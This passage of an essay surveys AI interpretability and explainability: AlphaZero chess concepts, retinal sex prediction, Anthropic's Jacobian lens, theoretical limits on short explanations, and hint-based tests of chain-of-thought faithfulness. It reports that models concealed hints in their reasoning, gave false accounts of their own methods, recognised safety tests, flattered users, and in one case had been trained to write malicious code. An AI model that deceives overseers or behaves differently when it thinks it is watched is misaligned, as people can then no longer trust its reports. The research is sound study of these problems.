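Here zₜ⁺ is the list of activations after t moves of the chosen plan, and zₜ⁻ is the same for a rejected plan. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which measures how strongly the concept is present. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small leaves most of them at zero. The inequality needs some margin because an all-zero v would otherwise satisfy it. If AlphaZero chose a plan to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

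This produced many candidates, and Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

- *Teachability.* They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the teacher on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
- *Novelty.* They checked whether they could rebuild v more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This eliminated another 27.1% of what was left.

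Fewer than 2% of the candidates remained. The researchers then recruited four grandmasters, including former and current world champions, and did not tell them what the concepts were. Each grandmaster tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried a new set.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
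| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The paper prints the last score as 7 of 15, but its other figures fit 7 of 16.) Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moves a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, which provokes Black into chasing it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, whereas White would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

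That explains one puzzle in words, but it is much harder to say what it has in common with the other puzzles for the same concept. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses the opponent's weaknesses to serve long-term and defensive aims, but admit that this may not capture it fully. The grandmaster who studied it went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. If the grandmaster did learn the concept, it was from examples, which is how most chess expertise is acquired, and the knowledge may now be as tacit as it was in AlphaZero. The researchers also have an exact mathematical description of the concept, but no player could use it during a game.

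The experiment with grandmasters provides weaker evidence than the filtering that came before it. During the filtering, the researchers compared networks taught with a concept's positions against networks taught with random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the random positions helped much less. They made no such comparison with people, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but consider it less likely in players who routinely look for unobvious ideas. The experiment also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. The researchers call the result a proof of concept.

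### Telling a person's sex from the retina

Eye doctors couldn't tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network could. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated this. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues then reached 93% on the same measure in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), and their network correctly labelled 78.6% of photographs from an outside source. This confirmed that a network could do the task, but no doctor could say which features of the photographs the networks were using.

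Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out. They trained their own network and used post hoc tools to produce images of what seemed to matter to it. From these they wrote down 14 guesses about how men's and women's retinas differ. Nine held up on a separate set of photographs, and five of those nine held up again on another set. According to *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries*, a conference abstract of the same work, men's eyes had:

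- a greater total length of blood vessels
- more points where vessels meet
- more branches
- more of the upper quarter on the temple side covered by vessels
- a darker area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye

The researchers then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the doctors had done no better than chance and no better than 31 people with no expertise. After it, their performance had improved by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect. But a standard deviation measures how much scores vary, so we can't tell from this figure how many photographs the doctors got right or how close they came to matching the network.

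The training turned a network's discovery into knowledge that people can state and teach, much as the instruction sheet did for chick-sexing. It is less clear that this knowledge explains how the network reaches its answers. Researchers can use new photographs to confirm that men's retinal vessels have more branches, but the network might still judge by something else. To rule this out, they would have to alter only the branches in a photograph and see whether the network changed its answer.

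The known signs probably account for only part of what the networks detect. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) describes an earlier formula that used measurable features such as the colour of the retina, the shape of the optic disc and the path of the vessels. The formula ranked pairs of young adults correctly 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and 93% to 97% for the networks. These figures come from different groups of people, so the comparison is only rough. In March 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* described the specific features behind the networks' predictions as still hard to identify, even with heat maps.

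### What a language model is able to put into words

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which of a model's internal states it could put into words if the occasion arose. They worked at Anthropic, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they calculated

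J = the average of ∂h′ / ∂h

where h is the layer's activations at one point in a text, and h′ is the final layer's activations at that point or later. The fraction measures how much a tiny change in h would change h′. The model already has a step that turns its final activations into a score for every token. By applying J and then this step to the activations in a middle layer, the researchers get a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model say. They averaged over a thousand texts to separate what the model could say in general from what it happened to be about to say in one text. They call the method the Jacobian lens, and they call the activity it captures the J-space.

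When the model was given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" to complete, the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in a smaller model.

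The J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations at any layer, with about 25 token directions active at once. Even for a single concept, it usually accounts for only 6% or 7% of the variation in the model's representation. But it largely controls what the model can report. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced the J-space part of the model's representation of its choice with that of another item, the new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with only 5% when they replaced the rest of the representation instead.

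Other tasks don't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens showed "Spanish" during both tasks, so finding a concept in a network doesn't prove that the concept produced the answer.

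Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the strongest J-space directions. The model could still judge the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage. Under the heaviest suppression, it failed almost completely at questions that required an unstated intermediate step, and it became much worse at analogies, translation and writing sonnets. It did better at arithmetic problems when it could write out its working, presumably because the text then held what the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

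This resembles Smolensky's division between rule-following and intuition, since one part of the system handles reportable steps while a much larger part does fluent, practised work. But the larger part isn't necessarily beyond explanation. Much of it seems to handle grammar and bookkeeping. For example, a model can break its lines at the right width while the lens shows no numbers. The model doesn't put this count into words unless a question calls for it, but researchers had already worked out a good deal about how a model tracks its position in a line. They can describe its method as a set of separate features or as movement along a curve.

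The lens also misses concepts that don't correspond to single tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues say it captures the model's workspace "approximately and incompletely". When they swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, the answer changed as predicted in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps of small numbers often failed, either because the model calculates with them outside the J-space or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

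Anthropic was studying its own models, so outside checks matter. The company published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which includes *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the work. Their questions led Anthropic to revise its report before publication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example that anyone can repeat on an open model, and concludes that the findings don't settle whether Claude has experiences.

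### Where the work stands in late 2026

Researchers have become more cautious about sparse autoencoders. In early 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford tested whether turning up a feature would make a model write about the concept in the feature's label. Asking the model to write about the concept worked better, and so did simpler ways of finding a direction in the model's activations. A label based on the texts that activate a feature may therefore not accurately describe what the feature does.

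In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. The team had tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations, and ordinary probes did better than probes built from autoencoder features, especially on kinds of request missing from the training data. The result matters because detecting harmful requests is useful in practice, but the test favoured ordinary probes, since the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. The team kept autoencoders as a tool for exploring what a model has learned when there are no labels to fit a probe to. Later that year, it said it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to methods that help with particular practical problems.

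Gurnee and colleagues give examples of evidence that an auditor can use without understanding the rest of the network. In a model that training had disposed to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers suppressed those representations, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour that it had not shown before.

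An auditor who swaps "spider" for "ant" can show that the concept influenced an answer. Showing that nothing else did is much harder, because an auditor who finds no trace of a motive with a lens may have missed it. Some researchers argue that no short and complete explanation of a large network is possible even in principle. The methods available in late 2026 fall short for more ordinary reasons, such as unexplained corrections, concepts that don't fit into one token, and interventions that work only some of the time.

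## Whether some judgments have no short explanation

Better instruments might fill the gaps in what researchers can read from a network today. They would be no help if some judgments were too complicated for any explanation a person could use, as Lipson assumed when he compared us to a dog listening to Shakespeare. Someone who thinks a judgment can't be explained even in principle may mean any of three things:

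- No short account describes it exactly.
- No account of it is simple enough for a person to grasp.
- There is no account of it at all.

An explanation can be easy to grasp but only roughly right, or short and exact but impossible to learn anything from.

### Most possible rules have no short description

Suppose a doctor decides whether to call for help by checking ten signs, each present or absent. The signs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, so any rule she might follow fits in a table of 1,024 yes-or-no answers, or 1,024 bits. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ such tables, and simple counting shows that hardly any of them have a much shorter description:

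1. A description is itself a string of bits, and each string describes at most one table.
2. Fewer than 2¹⁰²⁴⁻ᵏ strings are shorter than 1,024 − k bits.
3. So fewer than one table in 2ᵏ has a description that saves more than k bits.

Fewer than one table in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the table itself. The rule "Call for help if at least three signs are present" describes one of the exceptions.

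With ten signs this hardly matters, since 1,024 bits is only 128 characters of plain text. But each additional sign doubles the size of the table. With 30 signs, a typical rule takes about 134 million characters to write down, the length of a few hundred novels. So an enormous number of rules have no short exact account. We can't tell from the counting argument whether any person or machine judges by one of them.

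Mathematicians use Kolmogorov complexity, K, to measure how far a rule can be shortened. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the rule. A table of a billion identical answers has a very low K, while a table filled in by tossing a coin almost certainly has a K close to its own length. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most the length of a translator between the two languages, which is the same for every rule. No general method can calculate K. Finding a shorter program proves that a rule is simpler than it looked, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

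### The Complexity Gap Theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses K to set a limit on explanations of AI. Rao treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function g that imitates f and is simple enough for people to interpret. According to the Complexity Gap Theorem,

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The proof takes two lines. If g matched f on every input, the program for g would compute f as well, so f could not need a longer one.

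The theorem is true, but it guarantees only one mistake, possibly on an input that nobody will ever meet. It also applies only to explanations that try to reproduce everything the model does. "His lips are greyish" explains the doctor's alarm about one patient, but nobody would expect a student to reproduce all her judgments from it.

A model's K can also be far smaller than its file. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, so if its engineers had made the training exactly repeatable and kept the program and the starting numbers for its random choices, anyone with enough computing power could regenerate every weight. The program and those numbers would then describe the network exactly, and be much shorter than the list of weights. But nobody could learn from reading them why AlphaGo Zero plays one corner sequence rather than another.

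Explanations that are allowed some errors can be shorter. Even for a random table of 1,024 answers, someone could record 768 and guess the more common answer among the rest, making at most 128 errors, or 12.5%. This contradicts Rao's claim of a larger minimum error for random tables. Explanations of structured data can be much shorter still. Rao considers data with 1,000 measurements that vary in only about ten independent ways. If we divide each measurement into ten levels, a table needs about 10¹⁰ entries instead of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Nobody could read ten billion entries either, but that number is an upper limit, and a simple rule might cover them all.

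Rao also argues that an account of the model's behaviour near a single case can be very short. If the output never changes by more than L per unit of distance between inputs, then within a distance r it changes by at most Lr. With L = 2 and r = 0.05, if a loan applicant scores 0.3, every applicant within that distance scores between 0.2 and 0.4. This is true and short, but it only repeats the result and gives no reason for it. For wider neighbourhoods, where one number isn't enough, Rao's proof doesn't count the bits needed to store the different outputs, so it doesn't establish that a short account exists.

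### Exact explanations of single answers

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit that applies to single inputs too. They show that four things can't all hold: the task is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. By "completely faithful" they mean that a program could use the explanation to calculate the model's output probabilities as precisely as anyone likes. In slightly simplified notation, their inequality is:

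−log₂ Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

- Q(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the right output y for input x.
- ℓ is the length of the explanation in bits.
- C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x.
- c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model or the input.

Someone with a completely faithful explanation can work out the model's probabilities, and then needs only −log₂ Q(y|x) more bits to pick out y. The explanation and these extra bits together describe y, so their combined length can't be less than that of y's shortest description. The remaining term counts the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends. Suppose the right answer to a question takes 1,000 bits to describe, and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,024, so picking it out takes 10 bits. Ignoring c, the explanation must then be at least 971 bits long, or about 121 characters.

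That would be easy to read, so the limit matters only when the output is much more complex, as a long essay or a detailed picture may be. It doesn't constrain explanations of a yes-or-no judgment, because a few bits are enough to specify "yes" and the constant c covers them. A completely faithful explanation in this sense could be "yes, with a probability of 70%". Suzuki and Wang point out that their theorem can apply to a model's internal states if we count them as part of the output. A complete explanation would then have to specify those states too, but a doctor who asks why a program flagged a patient seldom wants that.

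They admit that nobody can calculate how complex real tasks are. They hypothesize that tasks such as writing text are too complex for a short program. One reason they give is that programs wrote poorly until large language models arrived. They advise giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. Like Rao's theorem, their result rules out a short exact account of some models but allows partial accounts that people can understand.

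### Real tasks have structure

A random table can't be learned from examples. Someone who has seen 1,000 of its 1,024 answers still has to guess the other 24. So when a system judges new cases well after training on a few, its judgments must have structure, which allows a description shorter than a full list of them.

Suppose a task has 20 yes-or-no inputs, which give about a million possible cases. A network trains on 1,000 of them and gets 99% of the rest right. We could describe the full table of correct answers with the training program, the 1,000 training answers, and a list of the roughly 10,500 cases where the network is wrong. If the program takes 100,000 bits and each exception takes 20, the total is about 310,000 bits, less than a third of the table's size.

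*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) also connects generalising with structure. An equation and a starting point can replace a long table of an ideal pendulum's positions. Networks trained on randomised data may memorise it, but they never learn to generalise, because the data has no pattern to find.

However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a compressed computer file isn't obviously easier to understand than the original. The 310,000-bit description above is compressed, but it consists of a training program and a list of mistakes. They therefore conjecture, rather than assert, that people can understand what generalising networks learn. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that interpretability research can't succeed without it. The retinal signs that doctors learned from a network support the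 conjecture in one case, though it could still fail in others.

### Wolfram on computations without shortcuts

A very short rule can also produce results that are hard to foresee. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram studies cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule determines each new row from the one before. In one of them, Rule 30, a cell is black if exactly one of these statements is true: the cell to its upper left is black, or at least one of the cells directly above and to its upper right is black. If we write 1 for black and 0 for white and start from a single black cell, the next three rows are 111, 11001 and 1101111. Parts of the pattern soon look random.

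KMWorld's *AIs new type of knowledge* contrasts such automata with a falling coin. Using Newton's formula d = ½gt², we can calculate that the coin falls about 19.6 metres in two seconds without calculating where it was in between. To find a later row of an automaton, we have to work out every row before it, unless the pattern clearly repeats. Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility.

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram argues that irreducibility is fundamental to how networks learn. On his view, training picks out computations that happen to work from the vast number that are possible, rather than assembling a solution from parts an engineer would recognise. Many of these computations have no shortcut. A summary on his company's website says this helps explain why some of machine learning's successes "resist explanation".

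Irreducibility limits prediction more than explanation. We can explain why a cell in the thousandth row is black by pointing to the three cells above it and stating the rule. A full history might involve as many as a million cells, too many for anyone to hold in mind, but each step is easy to follow. Having to run a neural network's computation is also a small obstacle, because an engineer can run it in seconds and then examine what happened. *The limits to prediction in ecological systems*, a paper by Beckage and colleagues quoted in the forum post *The limited upside of interpretability*, similarly concedes that ecologists can often explain in hindsight how an ecosystem changed, even if no model could have predicted the change.

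The forum post uses irreducibility to argue that studying the fine details of a very capable AI system probably won't tell us how it will behave in a new environment. A commenter replied that rough predictions can still be possible. Nobody can predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, physicists can relate the pressure and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules. Wolfram's argument is a reason to expect that some networks have no complete account a person could follow. But it doesn't rule out a rougher account, and we would still need evidence that a particular judgment depends on an irreducible process.

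### Hendrycks and Hiscott on complex systems

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers are unlikely to explain large models by tracing their internal mechanisms. They compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule, and to a person choosing between two parking spaces. The driver may mention the shade of a tree, but often can't give a clear reason because "countless subconscious factors too numerous to name" influenced the choice.

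The parking example conflates what the driver can say with what anyone could find out. A psychologist could vary the shade, the width of the spaces and the cars on either side, and see which changes affect the choice. She might find dozens of small influences, or only two. Chicken sexers also seemed to rely on something nobody could name, until Biederman and Shiffrar found that one visible contrast was enough to decide most cases.

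Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could distil the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, into a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, a billion times smaller. If someone could, they say, engineers could probably replace the model with a much simpler one. They are surely right about the whole model. But much of its size may come from stored facts, and nobody needs all of them to understand one answer. We couldn't summarise an encyclopedia in a paragraph either, but we can explain in a sentence why it gives Canberra as the capital of Australia.

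The argument that some judgments have no short explanation is more persuasive for rare cases. A short explanation describes the common pattern and leaves out the exceptions, which are often where a system does harm. An auditor could ask for a separate explanation of each exception, but only after finding it.

They also give evidence that the work is going badly:

- A 2020 paper found that some maps of which parts of an image matter to a network barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. Such maps can't be showing what the network learned.
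- In 2021, researchers found that one unit in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they used different text.
- In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the units that handled one task in a model with 70 billion weights. When the format of the task changed slightly, those units explained less of what the model did.

This record is a reason to expect slow progress. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, likewise says that analyses are often incomplete, and that most current methods for tracing a model's computation explain only a single token, not behaviour across many tokens. But failed attempts don't prove that a task is impossible in principle. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to sceptics that networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people.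 He argues that they should therefore be easier to understand than living things, which biologists are still trying to understand. He concedes that he has no clear example of interpretability making AI safer. When a version of ChatGPT began flattering users excessively, people noticed the problem by observing its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody needed to study its internal mechanisms to fix it.

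Hendrycks and Hiscott argue against one kind of explanation of models, but their case depends on people being able to understand another kind. They want researchers to start from patterns of activity across many units, as psychologists start from behaviour rather than single neurons. They say researchers have already used this approach to make models more honest.

### If a model could be explained, would it be an expert system?

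Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, turns this thought into a general proof about large language models (LLMs):

1. Suppose someone could fully explain an LLM.
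2. A full explanation is a set of human-readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than LLMs.
5. So the rules can't describe everything the LLM does, which contradicts the assumption.

Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities of LLMs are exactly the ones that nobody can explain.

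The argument is ambiguous about what "human-readable" means. An LLM is already a finite set of rules, such as "multiply this number by 0.31 and add it to that one". A person can read any one of these rules, but not billions of them. If such rules count as human-readable, then a complete set exists, and an expert system made from it would match the LLM perfectly, so step 4 is false. If Cheng means only a set of rules that a person could grasp as a whole, step 2 defines explanation so narrowly that it excludes every account of a single answer and every account that is only approximately right.

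On this narrower meaning, step 4 needs to cover every graspable set of rules that anyone could write. Cheng's evidence covers only the expert systems that people did write, mostly by interviewing experts, as MYCIN's makers did. Before Kepler, no known short set of rules predicted the planets' positions accurately, even though one existed. Decades of failure do make it less likely that a short set of rules could do everything an LLM does. Hinton's remark is reasonable as evidence of this sort, but it isn't proof.

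Even if all five steps were sound, the argument's conclusion wouldn't follow, because they would show only that every set of rules people can grasp misses something. The rules might capture most of what makes a model useful and miss only a few odd cases. Cheng says the conclusion is stronger than Rao's, but gives no reason to think that the part the rules miss is the part that makes the model useful.

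Cheng also suggests that rules fall short because language and mathematics use discrete symbols while the processes inside a model are continuous, so translating one into the other always loses information. But x² + y² = 1 describes a continuous circle exactly with seven symbols. Cheng's better example comes from the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text, in which Cook Ding carves an ox by adjusting to the angle of his wrist, the direction of the muscle and the width of each gap between the bones, which all affect one another. Cheng grants that a thick enough manual could describe this in theory, but says that writing it is impossible in practice. That would make Cook Ding's skill too complicated for anyone to grasp in full, which is a much weaker claim than that it can't be explained. Cheng accepts that partial explanations of LLMs have scientific and safety value.

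### Gödel, Lucas and Penrose

Cheng cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a model can't explain itself, taking the theorem to mean that a sufficiently complex formal system can't fully describe itself. In fact, Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and with axioms that a program could list, can't prove some true statements. His proof relies on the system's ability to describe its own formulas and proofs as numbers. Some programs can also print their own complete code.

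In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that no computer program could match human understanding, and the physicist Roger Penrose later did the same. Suppose a formal system F could prove everything that a human mathematician can. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that means, in effect, "F does not prove this sentence." If F is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true. The mathematician can see this, so she knows something that F can't prove. The same argument works against any other system someone might propose.

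The standard objection, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised in 1960, is that she has shown only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, she would have to know that F is consistent, and a system that matched all her mathematical thinking might be too complicated for her to tell. People also make mistakes, so the system that matched her might be inconsistent.

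If Lucas and Penrose were right, human understanding would not be a computation, but it might still have an explanation. Penrose looked for one in physics. Their argument also gives no reason to think that a neural network cannot be explained, since everything a network does is computation.

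## Whether language models can explain their own answers

People can ask a language model why it gave an answer, which they can't do with a picture classifier, and the model will nearly always give a sensible reply. But even if an answer has an explanation, the model may get it wrong, and researchers can now sometimes check whether it did.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds two-digit numbers. Given 36 + 59, the model followed two paths at once:

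- *Rough size.* Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- *Last digit.* Features for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activated a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

Neither path gives the answer alone. But numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 identifies the right one. The estimate here is 92, and the nearest number ending in 5 is 95.

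The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, and it is a perfectly good justification of the answer. As a causal explanation it is mostly wrong. Both methods use the memorised fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, but at school the 9 in 95 comes from carrying the 1, whereas in the model it came from the rough estimate. The researchers also traced the answer within this conversation and found the same features as before. (The graphs leave some of the model's activity unexplained, so they can't completely rule out a carrying step.)

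The last-digit feature was also active in texts that don't look like sums. In one, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, which means adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which suggests that the feature helps produce the model's answers.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the false account to training. The model learned to add by getting sums right. It learned to explain addition separately, by what Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls "simulating explanations written by people", so its explanation didn't have to match its method. Claude isn't the only model that adds in an unusual way. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three other models represent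 numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that they add by a method like turning the hand of a clock.

A model's borrowed explanation can still be right if it happens to fit the case, as can the explanations that Nisbett and Wilson studied in people. Lindsey and colleagues told Claude about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and severe pain below the ribs on her right side, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model answered "visual disturbances" and added that her condition suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. In this case, the graph supported the explanation. Features for preeclampsia were active before the model wrote the word, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model's most likely answer became a loss of appetite, which points to a gallbladder problem instead. The woman's symptoms were typical of preeclampsia,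 so the standard medical explanation had a good chance of being true of the model as well.

### Testing written reasoning with a planted hint

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This could be more faithful than an explanation written afterwards. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the reasoning can affect the answer, though it doesn't have to. Anthropic found that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal ones. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of.

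Most tests of written reasoning don't look inside the model at all. They plant a cause and see whether the model mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different, wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it is C.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

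The faithfulness rate is the share of switches in which the model acknowledges the hint. If a model switches to the hinted answer on 50 questions and acknowledges the hint on 20 of them, its rate is 40%.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with six kinds of hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found faithfulness rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, and unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning. A reader who took detail as a sign of honesty would therefore have been misled.

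In March 2026, Young published results for 12 models whose weights anyone can download. He asked each model 498 questions, with six kinds of hint, and found 10,276 switches. He scored the reasoning in two ways. In one, another language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, a program searched for telltale words such as "professor", and three language models judged the remaining cases. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

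| Model | Rate by the single judge | Rate by word search, then judges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think (AI2) | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (ByteDance) | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% |

These rates are well above Chen's, but they don't prove that models have become more honest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the difference may come from more explicit hints, a judge that accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and changes in the model itself. A rate like "75% faithful" therefore means little without the wording of the hints and the rule for scoring acknowledgments.

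The choice of scoring method matters most for the professor hint, where the word search and its judges counted 97.3% of the reasoning as faithful and the single judge counted only 53.9%. The reasoning evidently often mentioned the professor without presenting him as a basis for the answer. Similarly, someone who writes "my brother recommended this car, but I chose it for the mileage" mentions the brother without saying that his recommendation influenced the choice.

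By the single judge's scoring, models acknowledged a hint least often when it was a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation (35.5%), and most often when it came from unauthorised access to the answer key (79.4%). Size made little difference, since QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think have the same number of weights.

Someone who reads only a model's final answer also usually won't learn about the hint. A rougher search for keywords found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, but a final answer that gave only a letter would also have counted as not acknowledging the hint.

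### What the hint test can miss

A model may switch answers by chance. If it was about equally likely to answer B or C, any extra text might change its answer to C, and reasoning that didn't mention the hint could then be accurate. Newell and Shanks raised a similar possibility about the shoppers and their stockings. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a single run isn't decisive. Asking a model to explain itself can also make its answers worse, so the answer it explains may not be the one it would otherwise have given.

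*CRoS* (2026), an October paper on training models to reason more faithfully, reduces the first problem by using only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. It also uses open-ended questions, because a model is much less likely to give a particular wrong answer by chance when it isn't choosing from four options.

The test also covers only the cause the researchers planted, so a model could acknowledge the professor and still misdescribe the other causes of its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with different reasoning each time. If a model says no when asked whether the first of two rivers is longer, and no again when asked whether it is shorter, at least one of its arguments is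 bad. Models trained to reason at length generally did better but weren't entirely faithful.

### Whether explanations help to predict a model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that tests like these only detect gullibility or mistakes, which are less common in better models. The hint test still works, since even the least suggestible of Young's models switched answers in about 20% of the hinted runs. But Mayne and Kang's own test is more useful because it measures whether a model's explanation helps someone else predict what the model will do next.

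For example, they gave a model a description of a patient and asked whether he had heart disease and why. A second model then had to predict the first one's answer about a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it. If A is the share of correct predictions, the score is:

(A with the explanation − A without it) / (1 − A without it)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, for a score of 0.3. An explanation that did not change accuracy would score 0.

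Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and all scored between 0.11 and 0.37. Explanations also worked better when they came from the model itself than when they came from another model that had given the same answer, even a stronger one. Nisbett and Wilson wanted the same comparison for people, between someone's own account and an outsider's. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that others lack.

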